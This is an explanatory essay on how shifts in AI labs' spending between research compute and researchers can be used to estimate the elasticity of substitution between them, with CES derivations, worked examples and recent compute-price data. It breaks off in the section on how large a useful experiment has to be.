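# Inferring how far compute can replace researchers from shifts in AI lab spending

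## Compute and researchers as inputs to AI research

AI labs spend their research budgets mainly on researchers and on the computing power to run experiments. Each can replace the other to some extent. A lab short of computing power can think harder about which experiments to run, and a lab short of researchers can run more experiments with less thought about each. Economists have an established method for estimating how far one input can replace another, which is to observe how a firm divides its spending between them as their relative price changes. The method comes from the study of wages and machinery. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied it to four leading AI labs and produced the first such estimate for this kind of firm.

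### What a lab buys

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train AI models by using specialized chips to adjust billions of numbers inside each model until its outputs fit a large body of data. The arithmetic those chips perform is called "compute", and it can be counted in operations or in hours of rented chip time.

Research compute (K) is the compute researchers use to train small and medium-sized models to find out whether an idea works. It excludes the compute used to train the model a lab means to release, often in one very large run, and the compute used to answer customers' requests after the release. Labs have also begun to run AI systems that carry out research tasks themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats that use separately from compute for experiments. This makes sense because running an automated researcher supplies something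 like labor, while experiments supply the evidence a researcher needs.

Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. This breakdown does not separate experiments from final training runs, so research compute is an unknown part of the R&D spending.

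Research labor (L) is the work of researchers and research engineers, who come up with ideas, write the code and interpret the results. Headcount measures it only roughly because researchers differ in skill. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites a survey of eight AI researchers. They guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one, and the median guess was a factor of six. Tadepalli makes a similar point, using Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, as an example. If labor were a sum of interchangeable units, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford, which is hard to believe. A good measure of L therefore adjusts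 for skill where the data allow it.

### One team's choice

Suppose a team wants to learn which of several changes to its training data would improve a model. Under a brute-force plan, one researcher spends two weeks training 40 small models on different data mixtures and comparing them. Under a more careful plan, the researcher spends four weeks reviewing the results of earlier experiments, discarding unpromising mixtures and planning tests that each settle more than one question, and then trains only 10 models. Suppose both plans give equally good answers. At made-up prices of $1,000 per run and $10,000 per researcher-week, the brute-force plan costs $60,000 and the careful plan costs $50,000, so the team should choose the careful plan.

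If the price of compute falls by half, the brute-force plan drops to $40,000 and the careful plan only to $45,000. Training the 40 models is then the cheaper choice, even though the science hasn't changed.

Economists describe the technical side of such a choice with a production function, which gives the most output a firm can get from each combination of inputs. For this team, 10 runs with four weeks of work and 40 runs with two weeks of work produce the same output. For a whole lab, the output is progress in algorithms, the methods it uses to build and train its models. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research compute and labor combine into research effort, which then improves the algorithms.

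Input prices come from the market and are not part of the production function. A unit of labor costs w and a unit of compute costs r. The choice of plan depends on the relative price, w/r, which rises when compute gets cheaper. For the team, a researcher-week cost the same as 10 runs before the price cut and 20 runs after it.

A lab's compute bill is the price of compute multiplied by the quantity, so the bill can grow while the price falls. The team's bill rose from $10,000 to $20,000 even though the price of each run had halved. An input's spending share is its fraction of the combined spending on research compute and research labor. The researcher share was 80% under the careful plan at the old price ($40,000 out of $50,000), and it fell to 50% when the team switched to brute force.

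### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage rise in compute per researcher when the relative price w/r rises by 1% and output stays the same. In response to a doubling of the relative price, the team went from 2.5 runs per researcher-week to 20, which is three doublings, so its σ over that step was 3.

Other teams would respond less. Suppose a team's work requires exactly 10 runs and four weeks, so it can't substitute runs for researcher time. When the price of a run halves, this team buys the same amounts as before, now for $45,000, and the researcher share rises from 80% to 89%. Its σ is zero. A more flexible team might move to about 17 runs and three and a half weeks, paying roughly $8,500 for compute and $35,000 for labor. Its compute per researcher about doubles as the price of labor relative to compute doubles, so the lower price and larger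 quantity of compute offset each other and the researcher share stays near 80%. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ = 1.

When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a rise in researchers' share of spending suggests that the two inputs are complements, which here means σ is below 1, while a fall suggests that they are substitutes, with σ above 1. The relationship is exact under a CES production function, a formula in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. A shift in spending is still only suggestive, because the inference assumes that labs choose the cheapest mix and that only the relative price has changed. A new research method that needs bigger experiments could shift the shares without any change in price.

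"Substitutes" and "complements" have looser meanings in everyday use than in economics. Inputs that economists call substitutes can still make each other more productive, so a researcher with more compute usually gets more done even when σ is 2. Complements need not be used in fixed proportions. A σ below 1 does imply a labor bottleneck, meaning that extra compute adds little unless the lab adds researchers too. A team that can only use compute and researcher time in fixed proportions would learn nothing more from a hundred free runs, because nobody would have time to design them or read the results. At a σ of 0.8, the bottleneck would come on gradually, and a lab would need a great deal of compute per researcher before extra compute stopped helping much.

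The elasticity of substitution dates from the early 1930s. In *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) studied how a change in the supply of labor or capital affects the division of national income. His rule was that increasing the supply of an input raises its share of income if its elasticity of substitution is greater than one, which is the spending-share rule stated in terms of quantities. Joan Robinson arrived at the same idea independently in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933), as García Molina (2005) recounts in *Capital theory and the origins of the elasticity of substitution (1932–35)*. She defined it by comparing the proportional change in capital per worker with the proportional change in relative prices. Chirinko (2008), in the survey *σ*, gives Hicks priority but notes that Robinson's version has proved more popular. Hicks later showed that the two definitions agree as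 long as doubling both inputs doubles output.

Hicks also listed three ways substitution can happen, each of which has a counterpart in an AI lab. Production can shift toward goods that need a lot of the cheaper input, as when a lab takes up research that needs many experiments. Firms can adopt known methods that were once too expensive, such as a sweep through hundreds of training settings. Cheaper inputs can also prompt people to look for new methods. This search takes time, so σ may well be larger over ten years than over one. Forethought reports that long-run estimates from other industries do tend to be higher. To explain this, it draws on the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that firms at first have no good use for a large increase in one input, but later invent ways of working that suit the new mix.

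### More experiments or better ones

One argument that labor can substitute for compute is that ordinary experimentation wastes compute. Whitfill and Wu note that additional labor can replace additional experiments by improving how experiments are designed and selected, for instance by using small runs to plan large ones. Forethought adds that researchers can stop hopeless runs early and optimize every layer of the software so that each experiment uses fewer chips. It also argues that a lab needs only one good route to progress, so if work that depends on huge experiments stalls, researchers can turn to other work, such as building better tools around an existing model. In theory, labor could even replace compute entirely, since an unlimited number of minds could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Forethought credits this example to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and does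 not offer it as a practical plan.

The case for treating compute and researchers as complements is that machine learning is an empirical field. Forethought, which is ultimately not persuaded by this argument, explains that researchers cannot work out in advance which ideas will succeed, so they have to run tests, and tests take compute. Careful design reduces the compute needed, but only up to a point, after which further thought helps little. The easy ideas also go first, so later ones need more testing. Model size may make this worse. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms that are good for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, might be bad for its far larger successor GPT-4. If that happens often, small tests are misleading, and labs have to run large ones however clever their researchers are.

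The disagreement is about how soon the savings from careful design run out and how well small experiments predict large ones, and settling either question requires empirical evidence.

Evidence from the rest of the economy leans toward capital and labor being complements. Chirinko reviewed decades of estimates, found them widely scattered, and judged that the weight of the evidence favored a σ between 0.40 and 0.60, with little support for Cobb-Douglas. Forethought doubts that such figures carry over to AI research, because a washing-machine factory has no clear counterpart to a small-scale experiment and gains much less from optimizing every step. This is a fair objection to borrowing the number, but it provides no better estimate. Forethought's own best guess corresponds to a σ between about 0.83 and 1, which is still in the range for complements.

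There is less evidence for research. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) took σ = 1 between compute and scientists as its main assumption. It then used the link between σ and compute's share of research spending to test whether the data fitted a higher or lower value. It checked this because, if scientists are harder to replace than Cobb-Douglas implies, the best investment path might put more money into scientists. Four years later, Tadepalli still describes estimates for AI research that range from perfect complements to substitutes.

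The value of σ matters to forecasts because AI systems are taking over some of the researchers' work, so a lab could in time multiply its research labor much faster than its stock of chips. If σ is below 1, scarce compute would then limit the speed-up, but if σ is above 1, progress might keep accelerating on the same hardware, which Whitfill and Wu call a software-only intelligence explosion.

The spending record covers a period when compute was becoming cheaper and more plentiful, whereas automated research would make research labor cheaper and more plentiful. In principle, an estimate from the first case can still apply to the second because, as Hicks pointed out, the elasticity of substitution (σ) of labor for capital is the same as that of capital for labor. In practice, the size of the change is a concern. Forethought notes that economists often estimate σ in settings where the ratio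 of labor to capital varies only about twofold, and automated research could change that ratio by several factors of ten.

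## How cheaper compute changes the split of spending

A CES production function expresses the rule linking spending shares to σ as an equation, so we can calculate σ from a change in the relative price and the accompanying change in the split of spending.

### The CES function

CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution", and the function is

F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

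F is research effort, K is research compute and L is research labor. The weight on compute, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the lab's methods rely on compute. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, so it is −1 when σ is 0.5, and 0.5 when σ is 2. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but as σ approaches 1 the function approaches the Cobb-Douglas form, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). Whitfill and Wu use this function for AI research.

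Suppose γ is one half and a lab has one unit each of compute and labor, so its research effort F is 1. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited compute would only raise F to 2, because the one unit of labor limits output. If σ is 2, F grows without limit as compute grows, and with one unit of compute the lab would still produce a quarter of its original research effort if every researcher left.

Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought the CES function into general use with a 1961 paper, *Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency*. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, discusses it as a case of multiple simultaneous discovery. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, notes that Solow and Trevor Swan had each used it in 1956, and that another economist traced it to a 1954 article by Dickinson.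 The 1961 paper also estimated σ for manufacturing industries by comparing countries with different wages, with estimates ranging from 0.72 for dairy products to 1.01 for nonferrous metals.

### The cheapest mix

A lab decides many things at once, including how much compute to use for final training runs and for serving customers. Whitfill and Wu simplify this into two steps, in which the lab first settles these questions, along with how much research effort it wants, and then chooses the cheapest combination of K and L that delivers that effort. Only the second step matters for σ, so the method doesn't need to explain why a lab wants as much research as it does.

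The cost of research, wL + rK, is lowest when the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on labor. If the last dollar of compute added more, the lab could get the same research effort for less money by spending slightly less on researchers and slightly more on compute.

The extra effort from one more unit of an input is its marginal product. Differentiating the CES function gives

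marginal product of compute = γ × (F/K)^(1/σ)

marginal product of labor = (1−γ) × (F/L)^(1/σ)

Each marginal product falls as the lab uses more of that input. A dollar buys 1/r units of compute or 1/w units of labor, so the last dollars are equally productive when

γ × (F/K)^(1/σ) / r = (1−γ) × (F/L)^(1/σ) / w

F appears in the same way on both sides and cancels. Collecting K and L on the left leaves

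(K/L)^(1/σ) = γ/(1−γ) × w/r

and raising both sides to the power σ gives compute per researcher:

K/L = [γ/(1−γ)]^σ × (w/r)^σ

Because F has dropped out, the cheapest mix is the same for a large research program as for a small one.

Bills are often easier to find than quantities, so the next step is to convert this into spending. The spending ratio S is rK/wL, which is compute per researcher multiplied by r/w. Multiplying through removes one power of w/r:

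S = [γ/(1−γ)]^σ × (w/r)^(σ−1)

In logarithms, this becomes a straight line:

ln S = σ ln[γ/(1−γ)] + (σ−1) ln(w/r)

When w/r rises by 1%, the lab uses σ% more compute per researcher, but each unit of compute costs 1% less relative to a researcher. The spending ratio therefore changes by (σ−1)%, which is why the slope is σ−1. If σ is 0.7, the extra compute only partly makes up for the lower price, and the ratio falls by 0.3%. If σ is 1.5, the extra compute more than makes up for it, and the ratio rises by 0.5%.

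This equation isn't specific to AI labs. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) derives the same line for AI capital and labor in the wider economy. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) illustrates the two slopes with household budgets. Food is a poor substitute for other goods, and people spent a larger share of their income on it when it was scarce and expensive. Factory goods are close substitutes for handmade ones, so their share of spending rose as the Industrial Revolution made them plentiful.

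### When the price of compute halves

Suppose a lab spends $50 million a year on research compute and $50 million on researchers. The price of compute then halves while wages stay the same, so w/r doubles. Compute per researcher rises by a factor of 2^σ, and the ratio of compute spending to researcher spending, S, changes from 1 to 2^(σ−1). Researchers' share of spending is 1/(1+S).

| σ | Compute per researcher | Spending ratio (S) | Researcher share |
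|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 | 59% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2 | 33% |

If the lab keeps its total budget at $100 million, these ratios determine how many researchers it employs and how much compute it buys. With σ at 0.5, it employs 17% more researchers and buys 66% more compute. With σ at 1, it keeps the same number of researchers and doubles its compute. With σ at 2, it cuts its research staff by a third and buys 2.7 times as much compute.

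Compute per researcher rises in every row of the table. It would rise at any σ above zero, because a lab with any flexibility uses relatively more of whichever input has become cheaper. A chart showing that each researcher at a lab has ten times as much compute as five years ago is therefore no evidence that compute substitutes for researchers in the economist's sense. The rise has to be compared with the change in relative price, w/r. If w/r also rose tenfold, σ is 1. If w/r rose a hundredfold, σ is only 0.5, and the inputs are complements even though each researcher has ten times as much compute.

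Total cost also doesn't help much in estimating σ. To keep research effort at its original level after the price cut, the lab would need to spend $73 million if σ is 0.5, $71 million if σ is 1, and $67 million if σ is 2. These totals are so close that telling them apart would take very good measures of research effort. The researcher share falls from 59% to 33% over the same three cases.

The same is true of whole economies. Nerlove recounts a calculation by the economist Richard Nelson for the United States between 1947 and 1960, when the capital stock grew about 3% a year faster than the labor force. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the predicted growth of output by only about a hundredth of a percentage point a year. But with σ at 0.5, the CES function implies that labor's share of income should rise by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year, enough to be visible over 13 years.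 Nelson concluded that σ mattered little for explaining growth over short periods. Nerlove replied that it could matter a lot over long periods, or when one input grows much faster than the other.

### Working backward to σ

An economist studying a real lab knows the spending but has to infer σ. One year of data isn't enough, because the equation for ln S has two unknowns, γ and σ. If the lab spends equally on compute and researchers, for example, then for any σ some γ fits that split. Lab methods that rely heavily on compute could produce the same split as a low price of compute.

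Data from two dates solve this if γ is the same at both. Subtracting the earlier equation from the later one removes the γ term:

Δln S = (σ−1) × Δln(w/r)

and therefore

σ = 1 + Δln S / Δln(w/r)

where Δ means the change between the two dates. In the top row of the table, S fell from 1 to 0.707, so Δln S is −0.347. The relative price doubled, so Δln(w/r) is 0.693. Dividing gives −0.5, and σ is 0.5, as it should be.

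With more than two observations, the same reasoning leads to a regression. If we plot ln S against ln(w/r), the points should fall along a line with slope σ−1. Whitfill and Wu instead regress the logarithm of compute per researcher on ln(w/r), so their slope is σ itself. The two versions are algebraically the same, since the spending ratio S is compute per researcher multiplied by r/w. They also give each lab its own constant, so one lab can rely on compute more than another throughout the period.

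For a given shift in spending, the direction of the change in relative price determines whether σ is above or below 1. If S and w/r moved in opposite directions, Δln S / Δln(w/r) is negative and σ is below 1. If they moved in the same direction, σ is above 1. The size of the price change determines how far σ is from 1. Combining one observed shift in spending, a rise in the researcher share from 50% to 59%, with different changes in the relative price shows both effects.

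| Change in w/r | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| Halves | 1.5 |
| No change | None fits |
| Rises by 20% | −0.9 (impossible) |
| Doubles | 0.5 |
| Rises fourfold | 0.75 |
| Rises tenfold | 0.85 |

The spending data are identical in all six rows. They fit substitutes if compute became more expensive relative to researchers, and complements if it became cheaper. A news report that researchers now take up a larger share of a lab's budget is therefore consistent with either, unless we also know how relative prices changed. Knowing the quantities of compute and researchers would also be enough, because dividing spending by quantity gives the price.

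Substitution can't explain the change in shares in the two impossible rows. In one, the relative price stays the same, so cost minimization with a fixed γ gives the lab no reason to change its mix, and something else must have moved the shares. In the other, w/r rises by only 20%, but the researcher share climbs from 50% to 59%. Even a lab that kept compute per researcher constant would see that share rise only to about 55%. A negative estimate of σ therefore means that either the data or the model is wrong.

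An economist who knows that compute became cheaper relative to researchers, but not by how much, can still tell whether σ is above or below 1. If w/r rose fourfold and the economist believes it rose twofold, the estimate of σ is 0.5 when it should be 0.75. That error matters for forecasts, but both estimates imply that the inputs are complements. If the economist gets the direction of the price change wrong, complements will look like substitutes. The choice of unit for compute therefore matters a great deal, because the price can rise when measured in one unit and fall when measured in another.

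Large price changes also make the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in the spending data. Suppose σ is really 1, so the researcher share has stayed at 50%, but poor bookkeeping makes it look like 55%. The formula gives a σ of 0.71 if w/r has doubled, but 0.96 if it has risen a hundredfold. The error matters less after a large price change because a σ far from 1 would have caused a large shift in spending. For example, a tenfold rise in w/r would take the researcher share from 50% to 76% if σ were 0.5, and to 9% if σ were 2. If the method's assumptions hold, a lab whose shares hardly moved through such a change must have a σ close to 1.

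### Assumptions behind the method

*Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* (De La Grandville and Solow, 2016) gives the standard rule about shares under three conditions: two inputs, constant returns to scale and cost minimization. Using the rule to compare two dates adds two more conditions, a stable γ and full adjustment to the new prices, and the derivation uses all five.

- The lab minimizes cost at prices it can't influence. This is what makes the last dollar equally productive in both uses. It is a weaker condition than economists often impose on the economy as a whole, where they assume that each input earns its full marginal product. Trammell and Korinek warn against assuming that for the inputs to technology production. But a lab that captures only part of the value of its discoveries still has reason to make them cheaply.
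- Research effort has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles F. This is why F cancels and the size of the research program doesn't affect the mix. Progress itself can still have diminishing returns. In Whitfill and Wu's model, doubling research effort may less than double the rate of algorithmic progress, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way or duplicate work, and the cheapest mix is unaffected.
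- The weight γ is the same at both dates. Otherwise it does not drop out when one equation is subtracted from the other, and the formula attributes to prices a shift that came from new methods.
- The lab has fully adjusted to the prices at each date. Hiring takes time, as does learning to use a much larger stock of chips. Bontadini and colleagues point out that while firms are still building the organization they need to use AI capital well, the observed shift in shares understates the long-run response to a fall in its price.
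- Compute and labor are the only inputs, or at least no other input affects the balance between them.

The CES function assumes that σ is the same at every mix of compute and researchers. If σ varies as prices change but the other conditions hold, the two-date formula still gives the average σ over the range of prices the lab faced. That average is a fair description of the past, but it would apply outside that range only if σ were constant.

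Constant returns matter here because cheaper compute usually leads a lab to do more research rather than the same research for less money. If large programs use more compute per researcher than small ones, this growth changes the mix in addition to any substitution. *The Morishima Gross Elasticity of Substitution* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 2007) analyzes this case. The change in spending then gives a "gross" elasticity, which combines substitution with the effect of growth. Because σ measures substitution with output held fixed, the two are equal only if the best mix of compute and researchers doesn't depend on scale.

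Estimates of σ for manufacturing show how much these conditions can matter. The economist Victor Fuchs later reran the 1961 paper's regressions, changing them only to let the constant differ between richer and poorer countries. The estimate rose from 0.72 to 0.90 for dairy products, and from 0.91 to 1.32 for grain and mill products, a change from complements to substitutes. Phoebus Dhrymes estimated σ for American industries in 1957 from two equations, one based on wages and the other on the return to capital. The two should agree under the CES assumptions, but for primary metals one gave about 0.1 and the other 0.97. Nerlove reviewed this literature and found that even slight variations in the period or the concepts used tended to produce drastically different estimates, often for no clear reason. Those studies had official statistics on hundreds of thousands of workers, so we should not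 expect to get a precise estimate easily from a handful of AI labs.

### Adding a third input

AI labs spend money on compute, researchers, and other things, such as buying and labeling data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models research effort with three inputs: human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running automated researchers.

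With a third input, such as data, a single σ may no longer describe how compute and labor trade off. If compute gets cheaper, a lab may change how much data it buys, which may in turn change how many researchers it wants. If wages rise instead, the lab could adjust its data quite differently. The trade-off between compute and labor then depends on which price moved, even when w/r changes by the same amount. Stern (2008), in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, credits this point to a 1934 paper by Arthur Pigou, which economists forgot before rediscovering its result decades later.

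The Morishima elasticity deals with this by specifying which price changes. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when the price of one of them changes by 1% and all other prices stay the same. If the price of compute falls by 1%, the ratio of compute spending to researcher spending rises by the Morishima elasticity minus 1, in percent. This is the same rule as before, with the Morishima elasticity in place of σ, but a change in the price of compute now has one elasticity and a change in wages has another.

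The elasticity of substitution between information technology and labor can differ considerably depending on which price changes. Using data from 12 countries in the two decades before 2020, excluding the software industry, Bontadini and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.59 when the price of the technology changes and 0.39 when wages change. If each elasticity is constant, halving the price of the technology would raise spending on labor relative to spending on technology by about 33%. Doubling wages, which has the same effect on the relative price, would raise it by about 53%. Both elasticities are below one, which indicates that technology and labor are complements, but an estimate for one price change can't be used for the other. Hicks's symmetry result, which would let an estimate from cheaper compute apply to cheaper research labor, holds with two inputs but may fail with three.

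Older studies usually report a different measure, the Allen-Uzawa elasticity, and treating it as σ can lead to the wrong conclusion about shares. Blackorby and colleagues give an example that is easy to apply to a lab. Suppose every unit of research needs a fixed amount of data, along with compute and labor that combine in the Cobb-Douglas way. The lab then always divides its spending on compute and labor in the same proportions, whatever their prices, so a sensible elasticity between them would be 1, as the Morishima elasticity is. The Allen-Uzawa elasticity is 1 plus the ratio of data spending to all other spending, so it is 2 if data takes half the budget, and it rises whenever data gets more expensive. Stern doesn't believe there is one true elasticity of substitution and argues for choosing the measure to fit the question. The Morishima elasticity fits questions about how relative spending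 changes when a single price changes.

The simple formula can still work when there is a third input. In the example with fixed data needs, the split between compute and labor depends only on w/r, so the two-date formula gives the right answer if the economist leaves data out of the shares. The same is true if all three inputs enter one CES function with a common σ. The formula fails when data is a closer substitute for one input than for the other. If good data saves a lab many experiments but little researcher time, a fall in the price of data reduces compute's share relative to labor's even when w and r haven't changed. An economist who ignored data would mistake this for a response to the price of compute.

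## Whether compute for experiments has become cheaper

Whether research compute has become cheaper depends on what counts as a unit of it, and there are three candidates.

- An operation is one addition or multiplication on a chip. Its price is the cost of renting a chip for an hour divided by the number of operations the chip performs in that hour.
- A unit of effective compute is an operation weighted by how efficient the algorithms are. If new methods let a lab train an equally good model with a third of the operations, each operation counts as three units, and the price of a unit drops to a third.
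- A near-frontier experiment is a test run whose size is a fixed fraction, say 1%, of the largest current training run. Its price is that fraction of r times the size of the largest run, where r is the price of an operation. Better algorithms don't change how many such experiments a lab can run, because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, they stretch the compute for experiments and the compute for the training run in the same proportion.

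### One set of accounts, three elasticities

Suppose a lab spends $50 million a year on researchers and $50 million on research compute, so S is 1. A year later it has the same researchers at the same wages but spends $75 million on research compute, so S is 1.5. During the year, the price of an operation fell by 30%, algorithmic efficiency tripled, and the largest training run grew fourfold.

In operations, compute now costs 0.7 times as much, so w/r has risen by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. The two-date formula gives

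σ = 1 + ln(1.5)/ln(1.43) = 1 + 0.405/0.357 ≈ 2.1

In effective compute, the price has fallen to 0.7/3, or 0.23 times its old level. The relative price w/r has risen by a factor of 4.3, and

σ = 1 + 0.405/1.455 ≈ 1.3

A near-frontier experiment costs 0.7 × 4, or 2.8 times as much as before. The relative price has fallen to 0.36 of its old level, its logarithm is negative, and

σ = 1 − 0.405/1.030 ≈ 0.6

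| Unit | Price of a unit | Units per researcher | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 0.70 times | 2.1 times | 2.1 |
| Effective compute | 0.23 times | 6.4 times | 1.3 |
| Near-frontier experiment | 2.8 times | 0.54 times | 0.6 |

The rows show different changes in what the lab got for its money. Measured in operations, a modest price cut led the lab to double its compute per researcher, which looks like eager substitution of compute for researchers. In effective compute, the price fell so far that a sixfold increase per researcher is only slightly more than proportionate. In near-frontier experiments, the price nearly tripled and each researcher got about half as many, yet the lab's total spending on them rose, as happens when a buyer has no good replacement for something that has become expensive. In Whitfill and Wu's regressions on real labs, compute and researchers are likewise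 substitutes when compute is measured in raw terms and complements when it is measured in near-frontier experiments.

### Rental prices and cheaper arithmetic

From 2023 to 2025, the price of a computing operation probably fell by a little over a fifth each year. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated American AI computing capacity from data centers' electricity use and valued it at the rental rate for each type of chip. Spending grew 145% in 2024 and 142% in 2025, while capacity grew 212% and 214%. Spending per unit of capacity therefore fell 21% in 2024 and 23% in 2025.

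Korinek and McKelvey assume that the rental price of any given chip stays constant, so the whole decline in their estimate comes from the move to newer chips that do more arithmetic per dollar. The estimate would therefore not reflect a shortage that raised the rent on every chip. They also note that counting operations understates how much chips have improved, because newer ones have more memory and faster connections.

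The size of the decline does agree with another source. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reports that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the price of a given amount of compute falls by about 23% a year (1/1.3 ≈ 0.77).

By May 2026, the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI, most likely because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. On October 1, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices again. According to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, the hourly price of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, went from $3.85 to $4.50, and that of the newer B300 went from $7.85 to $9.50. The newest chips had the largest percentage increases, so upgrading became a slightly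 less attractive way to save money.

A lab that kept the same chips and paid 30% more to rent them also paid 30% more per operation. A lab that switched to chips that were 30% more cost-effective would have paid about the same per operation as before, despite the higher rent. Many large buyers have long-term contracts, so the increase may reach them later. Even so, operations probably did not become much cheaper in 2026, and they may have become more expensive.

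Changes in the price of compute are hard to measure precisely, even for one chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. An economist who used transaction prices one year and advertised prices the next would record a 29% increase even if neither had changed. The date also matters, because rents can shift by several percent in a week. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in one week of November the implied rent on Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, while the rent on the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85.

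These errors would matter most in a year like 2026, because the estimate of σ is least reliable when the price hardly changes.

### Better algorithms

Effective compute has become cheaper much faster, and the rise in rents did not reverse the trend. Korinek and McKelvey use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. Together with better chips, this implies that the price of effective compute for training fell by about 72% a year in 2024 and 2025. Even with rents up 30% and no new chips, a tripling of efficiency would cut the price by 57%.

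More recent evidence suggests that algorithms have kept improving quickly. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The exact rate is harder to establish, because it depends on how one measures a model's performance. One common measure is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before later stages teach it to solve problems and follow instructions.

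Pretraining loss and capability have recently improved at different rates. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarizes figures from Kaplan's article for three versions of Anthropic's Claude model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. An efficiency index based on loss would show almost no progress between them. By contrast, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities.

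This uncertainty affects how far σ is above 1 in the invented year, but not whether it is above 1. If efficiency had grown tenfold instead of threefold, σ would be 1.15. If it had grown by only 50%, σ would be 1.5. Any improvement in algorithms makes effective compute even cheaper, and S rose, so the formula must give a σ above 1, which means that compute and researchers are substitutes.

The prices that AI companies charge their customers are for running finished models, so they are closer to the price of automated labor than to the price of an experiment. Korinek and McKelvey find that the cost of getting answers of a given quality from AI models has fallen by about 94% a year, but that doesn't show that experiments have become cheaper at the same rate.

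### The growing cost of the largest run

The compute bill for the largest training run is the price of an operation times the number of operations in the run. If that bill has risen faster than researchers' pay, near-frontier experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers.

For most of the past decade, the cost of a near-frontier experiment almost certainly rose relative to researchers' pay. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the leading training runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year. If operations got 23% cheaper each year, the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8 a year, which is faster than researchers' pay grew.

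The trend since early 2025 is less clear, because labs have published little about the size of their recent models. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that public estimates had typically been too high. If training runs have stopped growing, only higher rents for compute would still make near-frontier experiments more expensive.

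But a statement about most models does not reveal the size of the largest one. In a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, could still have used more than 10^26. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gave an earlier guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for a model that was probably Mythos 5. Nesov's newer comments use 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Fable 5.0 and suggest about 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next large run. That fivefold increase would fit the old trend if it took about a year. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov has already lowered some of them because of Kaplan's disclosure.

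The growth rate of training runs has a large effect on the estimate of σ. Only the growth of the largest run in the invented year varies here.

| Growth of the largest run | Price of a near-frontier experiment | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 times | 2.1 |
| 1.25 times | 0.88 times | 4.0 |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | −0.2 (impossible) |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 2.8 times | 0.6 |
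| 5 times | 3.5 times | 0.7 |

The estimate of σ is fairly stable, at 0.6 or 0.7, when training runs grow at the historical rate, but it can take almost any value when they grow slowly. If runs grow 1.43 times, their larger size exactly offsets the lower cost per operation, so the price doesn't change and no value of σ fits. An economist who assumed fourfold growth for a lab whose runs had stayed the same size would conclude that compute and researchers are strong complements, when the correct growth figure would imply strong substitutes.

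### How large a useful experiment has to be

The right unit depends on how many operations a useful experiment takes as AI advances. If the number stays the same, the right unit is the operation. If it shrinks as algorithms improve, the right unit is effective compute. If it grows with the largest training run, the right unit is the near-frontier experiment.

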